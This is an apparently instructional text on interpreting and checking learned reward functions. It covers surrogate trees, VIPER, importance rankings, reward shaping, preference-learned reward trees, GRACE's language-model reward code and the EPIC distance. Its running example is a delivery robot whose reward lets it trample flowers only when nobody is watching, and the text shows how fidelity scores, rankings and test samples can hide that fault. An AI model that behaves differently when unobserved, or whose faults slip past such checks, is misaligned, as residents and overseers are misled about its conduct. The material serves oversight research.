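A question that splits $N$ into groups $Y$ and $M$ reduces the error by $E(N)-E(Y)-E(M)$. Pruning usually adds a fixed penalty per leaf to the total error and keeps the version of the tree with the lowest sum. A common measure of fidelity is $R^2$, the share of the variance in the rewards that the tree accounts for.

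Hall suggests that features appearing often and near the top of the tree are probably the most important in the original function, and that features directly above or below one another may interact. He tested this on simulated data with twelve features, eight of which were noise. In a surrogate tree fitted to a more complex model of the data, the other four features held the prominent positions.

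### Six kinds of step

The robot never hands over a parcel in the flower bed, so its three features have six possible combinations.

| Step | $d$ | $f$ | $w$ | Robot's reward | Residents' reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-over, empty yard | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Hand-over, somebody present | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Ordinary step, empty yard | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Flower bed, somebody present | 0 | 1 | 1 | −5 | −5 |
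| Flower bed, empty yard | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −5 |
| Ordinary step, somebody present | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

If the investigator gives all six equal weight, the robot's rewards have a squared error of 173.3 around their average. Splitting them on $d$ reduces the error by 93%, to 12. Splitting on $f$ would reduce it by 38% and on $w$ by only 1.5%, so the tree first tests whether the robot handed over the parcel. If the investigator stops there, the tree predicts a reward of 9 for a hand-over and −2 for anything else. A tree fitted to the residents' own reward also splits on $d$ first, and predicts 9 and −3. Neither tree includes the flowers, so comparing the two would not reveal that the robot tramples them.

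For the next question, $f$ and $w$ tie, since each reduces the error from 12 to 8 among the four steps without a hand-over. If the software picks $f$, the tree gives −3 in the flower bed and −1 elsewhere, which looks like a flower penalty of 2 that always applies. If it picks $w$, the robot appears to lose 2 points on every step when someone is present. The tree becomes exact only after a third question, about the other feature, isolates the −5.

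The cost of stopping early is clearer if we plan the robot's route with the tree's outputs instead of the real rewards.

| Tree | $R^2$ | Largest error | Best route, somebody present | Best route, empty yard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d$ only | 93.1% | 3 | Shortcut | Shortcut |
| $d$, then $f$ | 95.4% | 2 | Tie | Tie |
| $d$, then $w$ | 95.4% | 2 | Shortcut | Shortcut |
| All three | 100% | 0 | Path | Shortcut |

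A robot that maximised the first tree would trample the flowers in front of the residents, which the real robot avoids doing. Wehner and colleagues warn that readable representations of a reward, including trees that imitate a neural network, can hurt performance. If the tree is used only as an explanation, the agent's behaviour doesn't change, but people who rely on the tree will mispredict that behaviour.

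The usual ways of keeping trees small make this problem worse. If the software stops when the next question would remove less than 3% of the original error, it rejects the second question, which removes 2.3%, and never reaches the third, which would have removed 4.6%. Growing the full tree first and then pruning it avoids stopping too early, but any penalty between 6 and 161 points of squared error per leaf still cuts the tree back to the single question about $d$. No penalty makes a two-question tree the best choice, because the questions about $f$ and $w$ together reduce the error much more than the first does alone.

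Another option is to put a small linear formula in each leaf instead of a constant, as in work by Hu and colleagues that Hall mentions. One question about $w$ is then enough for the robot's reward function. The leaf for an occupied yard contains $10d-4f-1$ and the leaf for an empty yard contains $10d-1$. A first question about $f$ would fit just as well and show the same fault, since the formula for steps in the flower bed would be $-4w-1$. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, describes an earlier use of such trees by Liu and colleagues, who fitted them to an agent's Q-values rather than to its rewards.

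### The sample behind the tree

Weighting all six combinations equally is optimistic, because an investigator often has only steps from the agent's own runs. When the delivery robot always takes its best route, it crosses the flower bed only in an empty yard, where the step earns −1 like any ordinary step. Every hand-over in these runs therefore earns 9 and every other step earns −1, so a tree with one question about $d$ fits them perfectly without including flowers.

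Testing the tree on held-out runs does not expose the problem, because those runs contain the same kinds of step and the tree's fidelity on them is 100%. The tree accurately summarises the rewards the robot collects, but residents would take it as a summary of the rule that produces those rewards.

Some randomness in the robot's behaviour helps a little. If we record the earlier robot, which chooses its better route in 88% of runs, for 100 runs with somebody in the yard and 100 without, only 12 of the 600 steps earn −5. A single question about $d$ now gives an $R^2$ of 98.7%, higher than with the balanced sample, although the tree is just as uninformative. A second question, about $f$, gives −1.48 in the flower bed and −1 elsewhere. This flower penalty of about half a point is wrong whether or not somebody is in the yard.

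The tie between $f$ and $w$ disappears in this sample because the two conditions are no longer equally common. Among steps without a hand-over, the tree always splits on the rarer condition first, and here the robot is in the flower bed on 100 steps while somebody is present on 276. If the counts in a sample are nearly equal, a few extra recordings can swap the order of the questions. Hall suggests judging stability by comparing the training error with the cross-validated error, which is found by repeatedly fitting the tree to part of the sample and testing it on the rest. That check would miss this swap if the trees are fully grown, since both orders then produce identical outputs. An investigator should therefore refit the tree on several samples, rely only on what stays the same, and compare the trees' outputs as well as their structure.

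A better sample includes situations that the agent avoids. Listing every combination of twenty yes-or-no features is feasible for a small reward model, but perhaps not for one that needs a rendered image for each query. Random combinations require fewer queries. If each feature is on half the time, a fault that depends on five particular values appears in about one query in 32, often enough for a tree to capture it. The model's outputs for unfamiliar combinations may be arbitrary, so it makes sense to report fidelity separately for the agent's own runs and for the constructed cases. The report should also give the largest error in each, because an average over all cases will mostly reflect the common steps.

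A surrogate tree can be badly misleading when it is fitted to steps like those in the reward model's training. Michaud and colleagues found a reward model that rewarded the absence of a goal block. Suppose a tree were fitted to such steps for this model, with two features, "the agent is on the goal" and "a goal is visible". The agent hides the block by standing on it, so the second feature is always the opposite of the first. Splitting on either feature would fit equally well, and the software could easily pick the first. The tree would then show the rule the designers intended, with very high fidelity, even though the model was rewarding the block's absence.

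### Trees that imitate the policy

Most surrogate trees in reinforcement learning imitate the policy, so each leaf holds an action instead of a reward. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced the best-known method, VIPER, which is designed to produce policies that software can prove safe.

VIPER starts from a trained neural network. In the first round the network plays, and the algorithm records the states it visits and the actions it chooses. A tree learns to predict the actions. In later rounds the latest tree plays, while the network supplies the action it would have taken in each state. The tree's mistakes lead it into states that the network would never have reached, so these rounds teach it how to recover. This much comes from an older algorithm called DAGGER. VIPER adds a weight for each state when it draws the training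 sample:

$$V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

This is the return that the agent would lose in state $s$ by taking the worst available action and then playing well again. The weight is large in states where a wrong move loses the game, and zero in states where every action leads to the same return.

Bastani and colleagues use a small artificial problem to show why unweighted agreement with the network is a poor guide to how well a policy performs. The best policy walks left along a corridor and turns off just before the end to collect a reward of $T$. A policy that always goes left agrees with it everywhere except at the turning, but earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees nearly everywhere, but earns a reward less than one point below $T$. A surrogate can therefore have excellent fidelity when every decision counts equally and still get the one that matters wrong, just as a reward tree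 can reach 93% while leaving out flowers.

The weights also keep the trees smaller. On the Atari game Pong, with positions and speeds as inputs instead of images, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAGGER needed 7,967. For a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, against 4,189 for the network. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) later argued that VIPER's trees still do not give the best trade-off between size and performance.

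Nobody can read a tree with thousands of nodes as a whole. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a person can always trace the branch that led to one action, but cannot work through a deep tree to explain its choices. Bastani and colleagues used a program to check their tree, so nobody had to read it. Checking the robustness of the Pong policy took under 3 seconds per state, while a tool for neural networks took between 12 seconds and more than an hour.

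For the delivery robot, a policy tree has an advantage over a reward tree because it needs only one split at the fork in the yard. The robot takes the path if somebody is present and the shortcut otherwise, and a resident would notice the problem at once. But the policy tree does not show whether the flower penalty or the step cost changes in an empty yard, and the investigator has to extract a new tree whenever somebody moves the fence.

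A surrogate can also have faults of its own. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong, and it played perfectly in ordinary tests. A theorem prover then found that the tree may lose when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, because the paddle swings back and forth. The original network did not fail in this case, although the researchers could not tell whether it failed in others. They repaired the tree by adding one question at the top. An investigator who finds a suspicious branch therefore needs to check it against the original before attributing it to the agent, which usually takes one query for a reward tree.

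### When two importance rankings agree

A tree also ranks features over the whole sample. The usual score is Gini importance, which adds up the reduction in error from every question about a feature and divides it by the total reduction from all questions. The name comes from a measure of impurity in classification trees, but for numerical rewards the calculation uses squared error instead.

Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos used surrogate decision trees to explain rewards in *Explaining Reward Functions in Markov Decision Processes* (2019). According to Michaud and colleagues, they fitted decision trees to a given reward function, using Gini importance to find the features that matter across all states and LIME to find those that matter for a single state. Russell and Santos claimed that people can trust these features as explanations of the reward if the local and global feature rankings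 correlate well.

This argument has some merit. If one feature explains most of the reward overall but hardly affects any individual step, one of the two methods has probably gone wrong. Hall found a similar disagreement in his simulated data. For one prediction, LIME gave the largest contribution to a pure noise feature, although the noise features contributed little over the data set as a whole. LIME's local formula had an $R^2$ of only 0.40 for that prediction. Hall could not tell from the disagreement whether LIME or the underlying model was at fault, but he knew which prediction to investigate.

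Agreement is much weaker evidence, as the robot example shows. The table below uses the six equally weighted steps. The LIME scores are the average sizes of the coefficients over those steps, with a weight of 0.1 per changed feature as before.

| Reward and method | $d$ | $f$ | $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's reward, Gini importance | 93.1% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| Robot's reward, LIME | 10 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
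| Residents' reward, Gini importance | 92.3% | 7.7% | 0% |
| Residents' reward, LIME | 10 | 4 | 0 |

All four rows rank deliveries first, flowers second and the presence of people third, so the local and global rankings agree perfectly for both the faulty reward and the correct one. A ranking leaves out the size and direction of each effect and the conditions under which it applies. The robot's fault lies in those conditions, so the rankings don't reveal it.

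Even this agreement depends partly on how the software broke a tie. The first row assumes that it put the question about $w$ before the one about $f$. With the other order, the shares of $f$ and $w$ would swap, because the later question removes more error, and the global ranking would disagree with LIME's. Under Russell and Santos's test, we would then trust one tree and doubt the other, although both give the same output for every step. LIME can also be unstable in its own right, since *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (2021) reports that small variations in its training data can produce drastically different linear functions.

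The argument fails most clearly when the fault is rare. Suppose hand-overs, ordinary steps and flower-bed steps are equally common in the sample, but only one step in 1,000 comes from an empty yard. A question about $w$ then removes about 0.015% of the error, so any sensible pruning cuts it. The remaining tree gives 9 for a hand-over, −1 for an ordinary step and almost exactly −5 for the flower bed. These values match the residents' own reward almost exactly, and the tree's $R^2$ is above 99.9%.

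What LIME adds depends on which function it queries. If it explains the tree, $w$ gets a coefficient of 0 everywhere and the two rankings are identical, because they describe the same simplified function. If it explains the original reward, $w$ gets a coefficient of −3.64 on each flower-bed step with somebody present. That coefficient is a clue, but averaging over all steps still ranks $w$ last. An investigator would do better to look for individual steps where a feature with a low global rank has a large local effect, and query the reward around them.

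In 2020, Michaud and colleagues preferred to examine the reward model directly because it "may harbor failure modes that are not captured in a simplified model". This objection applies to any surrogate, however well its importance scores agree with one another.

### Simplifying the reward before fitting a tree

Part of the problem with the robot's tree is that deliveries account for most of the variance in the reward but don't affect the choice of route, since both routes end in a delivery. The investigator can remove such variation before fitting a tree. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) search the rewards that differ from the original only by potential shaping and pick the one that is easiest to read. This simplified reward ranks all policies exactly as the original does, and they contrast it with Russell and Santos's surrogate, which will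 usually not be equivalent to the original.

They need a number for "easiest to read" and offer two. The first favours rewards that are near zero on most steps:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big|R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big|$$

The second cost function favours rewards that change little from one step to the next. Neither cost function captures everything that makes a reward readable, so Jenner and Gleave suggest showing people the best result for each. The potential $\Phi$ can be a neural network trained by gradient descent until the cost stops falling. The method only needs to query the reward function, so the function can have any internal form.

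Jenner and Gleave took a ten-by-ten grid where only the goal square earned a reward, and obscured that reward with several kinds of shaping, including random potentials. Minimising either cost function recovered something close to the original reward. They plotted the simplified rewards and did not fit trees to them, but an investigator could do both.

For the delivery robot, let the potential of each square be the return still available from there without entering the flowers. It is 9 for any square next to the door, including the flower bed, and 6 for the start. Each ordinary step on the path then earns $-1+1=0$ and each hand-over earns $9-9=0$. The step from the start into the flower bed earns $-1+9-6=2$ in an empty yard and $-5+9-6=-2$ with somebody present. Shaping reduces the sum of the absolute rewards, over all the steps of the two routes in both kinds of yard, from 48 to 4, the lowest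 total it can reach.

In this version, four of the six kinds of step earn 0. A tree fitted to it starts with $w$, the only first question that reduces the error, so the fault now appears at the top of the tree instead of in the last 7% of the variance. Asking about $f$ in each branch makes the tree exact. The robot loses 2 points for flowers if somebody is there and gains 2 points if not. The residents' reward, simplified in the same way, needs only a question about $f$ and gives −2 for flowers in either yard.

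The −2 in the simplified tree combines the flower penalty with the time the shortcut saves. If a new gate made the path one step shorter, the two values in the tree would become −3 and 1 after another round of simplification. Only the difference of 4 between the yards would stay the same. Deliveries earn 0 in the new tree, but the robot still has an incentive to make them, because their value is now included in the rewards for other steps. For example, ending the episode at the charging dock, one step from the start, would earn −7.

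Sampling matters here too, perhaps more than before. If the investigator minimises the cost over only the robot's own best runs, a potential of 8 for the start in an empty yard brings every reward in the sample to 0, so the tree can't show what earns reward. Jenner and Gleave avoided this in their grids by including every possible step.

Learned rewards were harder to simplify. Jenner and Gleave trained reward models in the same grids, some on comparisons between trajectories and some by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, using artificial data based on the true reward. The models trained on comparisons still looked very noisy after simplification, though the goal was somewhat easier to spot. The adversarially trained models differed even more from the true reward, and no choice of potential removed the difference. In mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car must climb out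 of a valley, the simplified rewards were also noisy, but much clearer than before simplification. Shaped versions of the true reward showed no such noise when simplified in that task, so Jenner and Gleave concluded that the remaining noise probably reflects errors in what the models had learned.

A small tree would hide those errors because it averages the rewards within each leaf. It would look simpler than the reward function it summarises, and only its fidelity would measure how much detail was lost. That detail may include both harmless noise and a rare fault like the robot's, so the steps with the largest errors are the ones to query next.

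## Learning the reward as a tree or as code from the start

A surrogate tree can differ from the reward function it imitates, possibly in a case that matters. They cannot differ if the reward function is itself a small tree or a short program, because the agent then trains on the same function that people read. But a small tree may fit the evidence worse than a neural network, and an agent trained on the tree may perform worse.

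### Reward trees from pairwise preferences

Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learn a tree from judgements about which of two trajectories is better. The judgements can come from people, from a program that knows the true reward, or from a language model whose preferences somebody wants to study. The algorithm repeats these steps:

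1. Show the labeller two trajectories and record which one is better and by how much.
2. Give every trajectory a score, so that the differences between scores fit the labels as well as possible.
3. Spread each score evenly over the trajectory's steps. The reward of a leaf is the average share of the steps that fall into it.
4. Grow the tree in the same way as a surrogate tree, by reducing the squared error.
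5. Prune the tree to the size that gives the lowest error on the labels plus a fixed penalty per leaf.
6. Pick the next pairs to label, favouring trajectories that might turn out to be very good.

If trajectory $i$ has score $\mu_i$ and length $T_i$, and spends $n_{xi}$ steps in leaf $x$, step 3 sets the leaf's reward to

$$r_x=\frac{\sum_i n_{xi}\,\mu_i/T_i}{\sum_i n_{xi}}$$

This is a crude way to assign credit. If the residents compare equal numbers of path and shortcut runs by the delivery robot, step 2 might give each path run a score of 0 and each shortcut run −2. Both steps of the shortcut then get −1, even though nobody minded the hand-over. A tree with three leaves gives −1 for the flower bed, −0.5 for a hand-over and 0 for an ordinary step. It correctly ranks the path (−0.5) above the shortcut (−1.5), but a new robot trained on it would get the most reward by never delivering anything.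 If the residents keep labelling while that robot trains, they will see it wander and rate those runs lower, which lowers the reward for ordinary steps.

Bewley and Lecue tested the method on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, landing a spacecraft, crossing a maze to reach food and driving a car to a goal. Each tree used 600 to 620 labels, which take a person about an hour to give. When the set of recordings was fixed and the labels were computed from the true reward, agents trained on the trees matched agents trained on the true reward in the pendulum and car tasks and did slightly worse in the other two. With labels from 62 people, the trees worked for the pendulum and the spacecraft but failed for the maze and the car.

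The tree for the car shows what went wrong:

| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.16 from the goal | 0.613 |
| Between 1.16 and 5.84 from the goal | 0.047 |
| Further away, outside a central corridor | −0.458 or −0.565 |
| Further away, in the corridor, facing away from the goal | 0.149 or 0.254 |
| Further away, in the corridor, facing any other way | −0.050 or −0.410 |

The car always started facing right, while the goal appeared in a random place. Most of the successful recordings showed the car driving straight ahead to a goal in front of it, so the tree learned to reward staying in the corridor. Bewley and Lecue call this causal confusion, and explain the reward for facing away in a similar way. Late in training, one agent drove straight ahead for an entire 200-step episode with the goal behind it. The tree assigned that episode about 51 points, compared with about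 63 for an episode in which the car reached the goal. Both were among the top 10% of episodes by learned reward, so a plot of that reward would not have revealed the problem.

Labelling during training can correct such faults if it goes on long enough. In the landing task, one person initially gave all the labels during the first 100 episodes. The resulting tree rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, and the agent crashed. When the same number of labels was spread over more of the training, the tree also penalised fast descents, and the agent almost matched one trained on the true reward.

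### Comparison with neural reward models

*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) compared reward trees with neural networks on three simulated aircraft tasks described by 30 features. Each model learned from 1,000 comparisons among 200 trajectories, labelled using a known reward. The paper also changed step 4 so that each new question is the one that most reduces the number of wrongly predicted comparisons.

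They measured how much return an agent loses by using the learned reward instead of the true one, as a fraction of what a random policy loses. These are the medians over ten repeats:

| Task | Neural network | Tree, new criterion | Tree, original criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly in formation | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase another aircraft | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Approach a runway | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

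The negative value means that agents did slightly better with the learned reward than with the true one, perhaps because it gave them more guidance. The new criterion helped in all three tasks, but the trees still performed worse than the networks. The gap was largest in formation flying, where the true reward is a plain weighted sum, which a tree can only approximate in steps. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap narrows as the true reward becomes less linear, although three tasks are too few to establish this. For both kinds of model, performance fell significantly only when about 20% of the labels were wrong.

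The trees had around 20 leaves, few enough to read in full. In the chase task, the true reward favours a distance of 20 from the other aircraft and subtracts 100 below an altitude of 50. The best tree, with 17 leaves, had learned the altitude limit. But its lowest distance threshold was 43.3, so its distance splits could not separate 20 from 2. The researchers suspect that too few comparisons covered this difference.

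They could also trace each reward back to the labels behind it. The low reward for flying below the limit was based on 30 steps from four trajectories. Another leaf gave a high reward for being more than 73 away from the other aircraft, which made no sense. It contained a single step, which was given the good score of a trajectory that was otherwise among the best.

### Differentiable decision trees

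Moving a threshold in an ordinary tree by a tiny amount usually changes no prediction, so gradient descent has nothing to work with. This is why Bewley and Lecue need separate stages for scoring, growing and pruning. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, replace each yes-or-no question with a probability of going left:

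$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

The weights $w$ and the offset $b$ determine the question, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the probability switches between 0 and 1. Training goes as follows:

1. Fix the depth of the tree and the lowest and highest reward a leaf may give.
2. For each step of a trajectory, average the rewards of all the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching them. This is the soft output.
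3. Add up the soft outputs to get the trajectory's return $G$.
4. Predict that people prefer trajectory $j$ to trajectory $i$ with probability $e^{G_j}/(e^{G_i}+e^{G_j})$.
5. Adjust all the questions and leaves together, by gradient descent, to make the recorded preferences more probable.

After training, the tree can also give a hard output, which is the reward of the single most probable leaf. Suppose a tree for the delivery robot has one question and two leaves, worth −5 and −1. It sends a step in the flower bed to the −5 leaf with a probability of 0.8, and any other step to that leaf with a probability of 0.2. The soft outputs are then −4.2 and −1.8, and the hard outputs are −5 and −1. A person can trace a hard output down a single branch, but not a soft output, because it is a weighted average of all the leaves.

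Kalra and Brown first tried the method on CartPole, where a cart must keep a pole within 12 degrees of upright while staying within 2.4 units of the centre of its track. They generated 2,000 comparisons between short pieces of random behaviour and trained a tree with three questions. Since the reward depended on only two inputs, they could plot each question as a heat map. The questions depended mostly on the pole's angle. None captured the limit on the cart's position, because when the cart moves at random, the pole usually falls long before the cart leaves the permitted range.

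| Reward used in training | Score, usual start | Score, start near the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, soft output | 190.9 | 8.8 |
| Tree, hard output | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |

When the agent starts from the usual position, the fault does not show in the scores, so Kalra and Brown call it silent misalignment. The neural network had the same fault, but they found it only by training agents and moving the starting position, whereas they could see it in the tree beforehand. The network's lower score from the usual start is weak evidence about its reward, because in three of its ten training runs the agent seems to have forgotten what it had learned.

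### Trees that take images as input

When the input is an image, the tree's questions may also need explaining. In a second set of experiments, each square of a grid shows a handwritten digit, and the reward is the digit's value. For the digits 0 to 3, a tree with three questions was enough. Kalra and Brown switched pixels on and off and plotted how each question responded. One responded to the vertical stroke of a 1 and the curves of a 2, and another distinguished 0 from 3. For all ten digits, they needed four levels of questions and found the tree's answers hard to explain.

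In the Atari games Breakout and Beam Rider, each question in the tree is a small convolutional network, so there is no threshold to read. The researchers instead sorted game frames by their probability of going left and looked at both ends of the list. In Breakout, the tree appeared to reward missing bricks and showed no sign of detecting when the ball hits one. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, it rewarded frames in which the player was about to hit an enemy but not the yellow flash that follows a hit. The screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life, so the tree probably failed to distinguish the two events.

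These readings are hypotheses, much like those drawn from saliency maps, because someone has to guess what the frames at each end have in common. Agents trained on the Beam Rider trees moved to one side of the screen and never fired, which fits the hypothesis, but agents trained on a neural reward model did the same. Adding the flash to other frames and querying the tree would test the hypothesis more directly.

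The table compares the policies trained on each reward. For the digits, it gives the percentage of the best possible return. For the games, it gives the average score over the middle half of the results, using the better of two versions of the tree.

| Task | Tree, hard output | Tree, soft output | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 to 3 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| Digits 0 to 9 | 92.9% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
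| Breakout | 16.6 | 29.3 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider | 64.1 | 94.9 | 254.9 |

The readable hard output did worst in every row. Kalra and Brown suspect it gives the agent too little guidance between the important events.

### Searching for reward code with a language model

A program can state some rules, such as one based on the distance to the nearest red ball, more compactly than a tree can. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) uses a language model to write such programs from an expert's trajectories. Unlike the earlier system Eureka, it needs neither a description of the task nor access to the true reward.

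1. Collect trajectories from the expert and from an agent that acts at random.
2. Show some of them to the language model and have it write a set of reward functions in Python.
3. Score each function with the discriminator objective from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which favours high rewards for the expert's states and low rewards for the others.
4. Pick a function, favouring those with high scores, and show the model its code together with states it misjudged. Ask for a corrected version and keep the best functions.
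5. After many rounds, train an agent on the best function if more data are needed. Add its trajectories to the negative examples and return to step 2.

In BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with written instructions, GRACE used eight expert trajectories per task. The comparison method, GAIL, is an adversarial imitation method and used 2,000. The table gives success rates for agents trained on each reward:

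| Task | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Open the door that matches the key | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Put two balls in the right rooms | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One reward for many tasks | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

The comparison favours GRACE because its functions received object types and colours as numbers, while GAIL's reward model had to recognise them in images. On four simulated robots, GRACE's code did better than adversarial inverse reinforcement learning for the four-legged Ant and about as well for Hopper and Walker. It did worse for Humanoid, with returns of 5,809 and 5,921 using two language models, against 6,512 for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. Sapora and colleagues think language models struggle with the long lists of numbers that describe Humanoid's state. GRACE made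 about 2,000 calls to the language model for each robot.

A perfect fit to the trajectories did not guarantee the right rule. On all the BabyAI tasks, the search found code that ranked every expert state above every negative one. But for the task with two doors, the search often proposed rewards that did not check the order in which the agent had to open them. An agent acting at random probably seldom opens both doors in the wrong order, so few of the negative examples would have exposed the omission. For the delivery robot, a function that only checks whether the parcel has arrived could also separate its runs from random wandering without accounting for the flowers.

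### Checking the code

The printed reward code for setting a timer on an Android phone shows how useful readability can be. The agent earns 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 more for typing the first digits correctly and 100 for entering the right time, even if the timer has not started. Users who disagree with that last rule can see exactly where to change it. The code also treats any request without digits as one minute, so an agent asked for a timer of "half an hour" would earn the full reward for setting one minute.

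The code for Hopper is much harder to understand because it refers only to numbered features. Its comments are also misleading. One describes a strong bonus when feature 0 is negative, as it typically is for the expert, but the line beneath it adds twice the negative value, which is a penalty. Counting every line that uses the feature, a value of −1 lowers the reward by 2.5 points and a value of +1 lowers it by 2, so the function slightly favours the positive value, contrary to the comment. An investigator should therefore run such a function on a few chosen inputs and ignore the comments until the outputs confirm them. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) similarly criticises Eureka's rewards as hard to interpret, although they too are code.

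GRACE avoids images where possible. On the phone, its reward function reads a text description of the screen's elements instead of the pixels. Sapora and colleagues suggest that future versions could call an object detector from the code. A line of code that checks whether a person is in the yard would be easy to read, but only as reliable as the detector.

### People's preferences and the agent's goal

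A reward learned from people's comparisons describes what those people prefer. If the residents compare the delivery robot's runs, a good tree will penalise trampling the flower bed whether or not anybody is there. It will not show that the existing robot tramples flowers when the yard is empty, because the comparisons contain no information about why the robot acts as it does. A reward learned from the robot's own trajectories should contain the condition on $w$. The residents would benefit most from having both rewards, because the condition appears in only one of them.

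Once somebody trains a new agent on the preference tree, the tree both describes the residents and serves as that agent's training reward, as Bewley and colleagues point out. Goal misgeneralisation is still possible.

Using a language model to write the reward also influences which reward is recovered. When the recordings fit both "avoid flowers" and "avoid flowers when watched", a language model would presumably write the first, because a sensible designer would want that. This tendency may be part of why GRACE needs so few trajectories, and it does no harm when the expert's goal is sensible, as it was in all of Sapora and colleagues' experiments. In an investigation of a faulty robot, it could hide the fault. Nobody knows yet how GRACE would perform on an agent with a strange goal, but researchers could test this by running it on agents trained on deliberately odd rewards.

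### Choosing between a readable reward and a surrogate tree

Learning a readable reward makes most sense when the agent has not yet been trained and a short list of meaningful features describes the task. The designers can read the tree, collect more comparisons where it looks wrong and correct it before any agent acts on it. They can also train a neural reward model on the same labels as a check. If the network predicts new comparisons much better, the tree is probably missing something people care about.

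If a neural reward model is already in use, checking it with a surrogate tree and direct queries is better than learning a new tree from the same preferences. The new tree might not share the old model's faults, so it could look fine while the agent kept training on the old model. Kalra and Brown propose fitting differentiable trees to existing reward models in future work, which would make those trees surrogates too.

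For tasks with images, the designers may find that only the soft output trains a good agent. If they train with the soft output but read the hard output, they are again reading an approximation of the reward used in training, and they need to measure its fidelity.

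## Measuring the gap between a recovered and a reference reward

Someone reading a recovered reward may find a fault in it but not be able to tell how much the fault matters. If they can write down a reference reward, the function that the recovered one should match, they can measure the difference between the two. To check the delivery robot, the residents would compare the recovered $10d-4fw-1$ with their own $10d-4f-1$.

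A useful measure should predict regret, which is the return lost under the reference reward when an agent maximises the recovered reward instead. For example, in an empty yard, a robot maximising the recovered reward takes the shortcut and earns 4 under the residents' reward instead of 6, so the regret is 2.

### Why raw differences mislead

The average difference between two rewards doesn't reliably show whether they lead to the same choices. Over the six kinds of step, the robot's reward differs from the residents' only for the flower bed in an empty yard, by 4 points, so the average difference is 0.67. If the residents doubled their own reward to $20d-8f-2$, the average difference from the original would be 5, although no choice would change. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that multiplying a reward by a tiny positive number and by a tiny negative number gives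 two rewards that are almost equal at every step but rank policies in opposite orders.

Checking only whether both rewards have the same best action avoids these problems but misses errors in how the other actions are ranked. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) puts this check at the weak end of a range of measures, with matching the whole reward at the strong end. Suppose a user prefers place A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A closes, it goes to C, the user's last choice. This example comes from Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. They wanted a distance that is unaffected by changes such as doubling the reward or potential shaping but still reflects a wrong ranking.

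### EPIC

Their distance is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It requires no policy training:

1. Choose a coverage distribution, which determines the steps to compare and how much weight each one gets.
2. Remove potential shaping from both rewards.
3. Calculate the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two over the chosen steps.
4. Convert it to a distance, $D=\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

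Step 2 replaces each reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

$S$ and $S'$ are states and $A$ is an action, all drawn independently at random. The earlier potential of 5 on the flower bed adds 5 points to the step into it and subtracts 5 from every step out. For the step in, the term $R(s',A,S')$ averages over steps out of the flower bed, so adding it cancels the extra 5.

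Multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it does not change the correlation in step 3. A distance of 0 means the rewards are perfectly correlated after step 2, 0.71 means they are uncorrelated, and 1 means they are perfectly negatively correlated.

For the delivery robot, the two rewards have a correlation of 0.97 over the six equally weighted kinds of step, which gives a distance of about 0.12. This calculation leaves out step 2, which does not change the correlation if the state records whether the robot is in the flower bed or has just delivered. Both rewards then depend only on the state that a step leads into, and the three averages add up to the same constant for every step. The two rewards are close by this measure, but the robot still takes the wrong route whenever the yard is empty.

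### How the coverage distribution affects the distance

| Steps compared | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| All six kinds, equally weighted | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| The robot's best runs, half of them in an empty yard | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Runs that always take the path | 1 | 0 |
| The four kinds without a hand-over, equally weighted | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The distance in the first row is small because hand-overs, which also dominated the surrogate tree, account for most of the variation in reward but don't affect the choice of route. If a delivery were worth 100 points instead of 10, the distance would fall to 0.015, but the robot would still lose 2 points in every empty yard.

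The third row is the most dangerous, because recordings of good behaviour are an obvious choice of test data. A robot that does what the residents want never enters the flower bed, so its runs leave out the only kind of step on which the rewards differ. Leaving out the hand-overs exposes the fault, but it would also hide a reward function that no longer rewarded deliveries.

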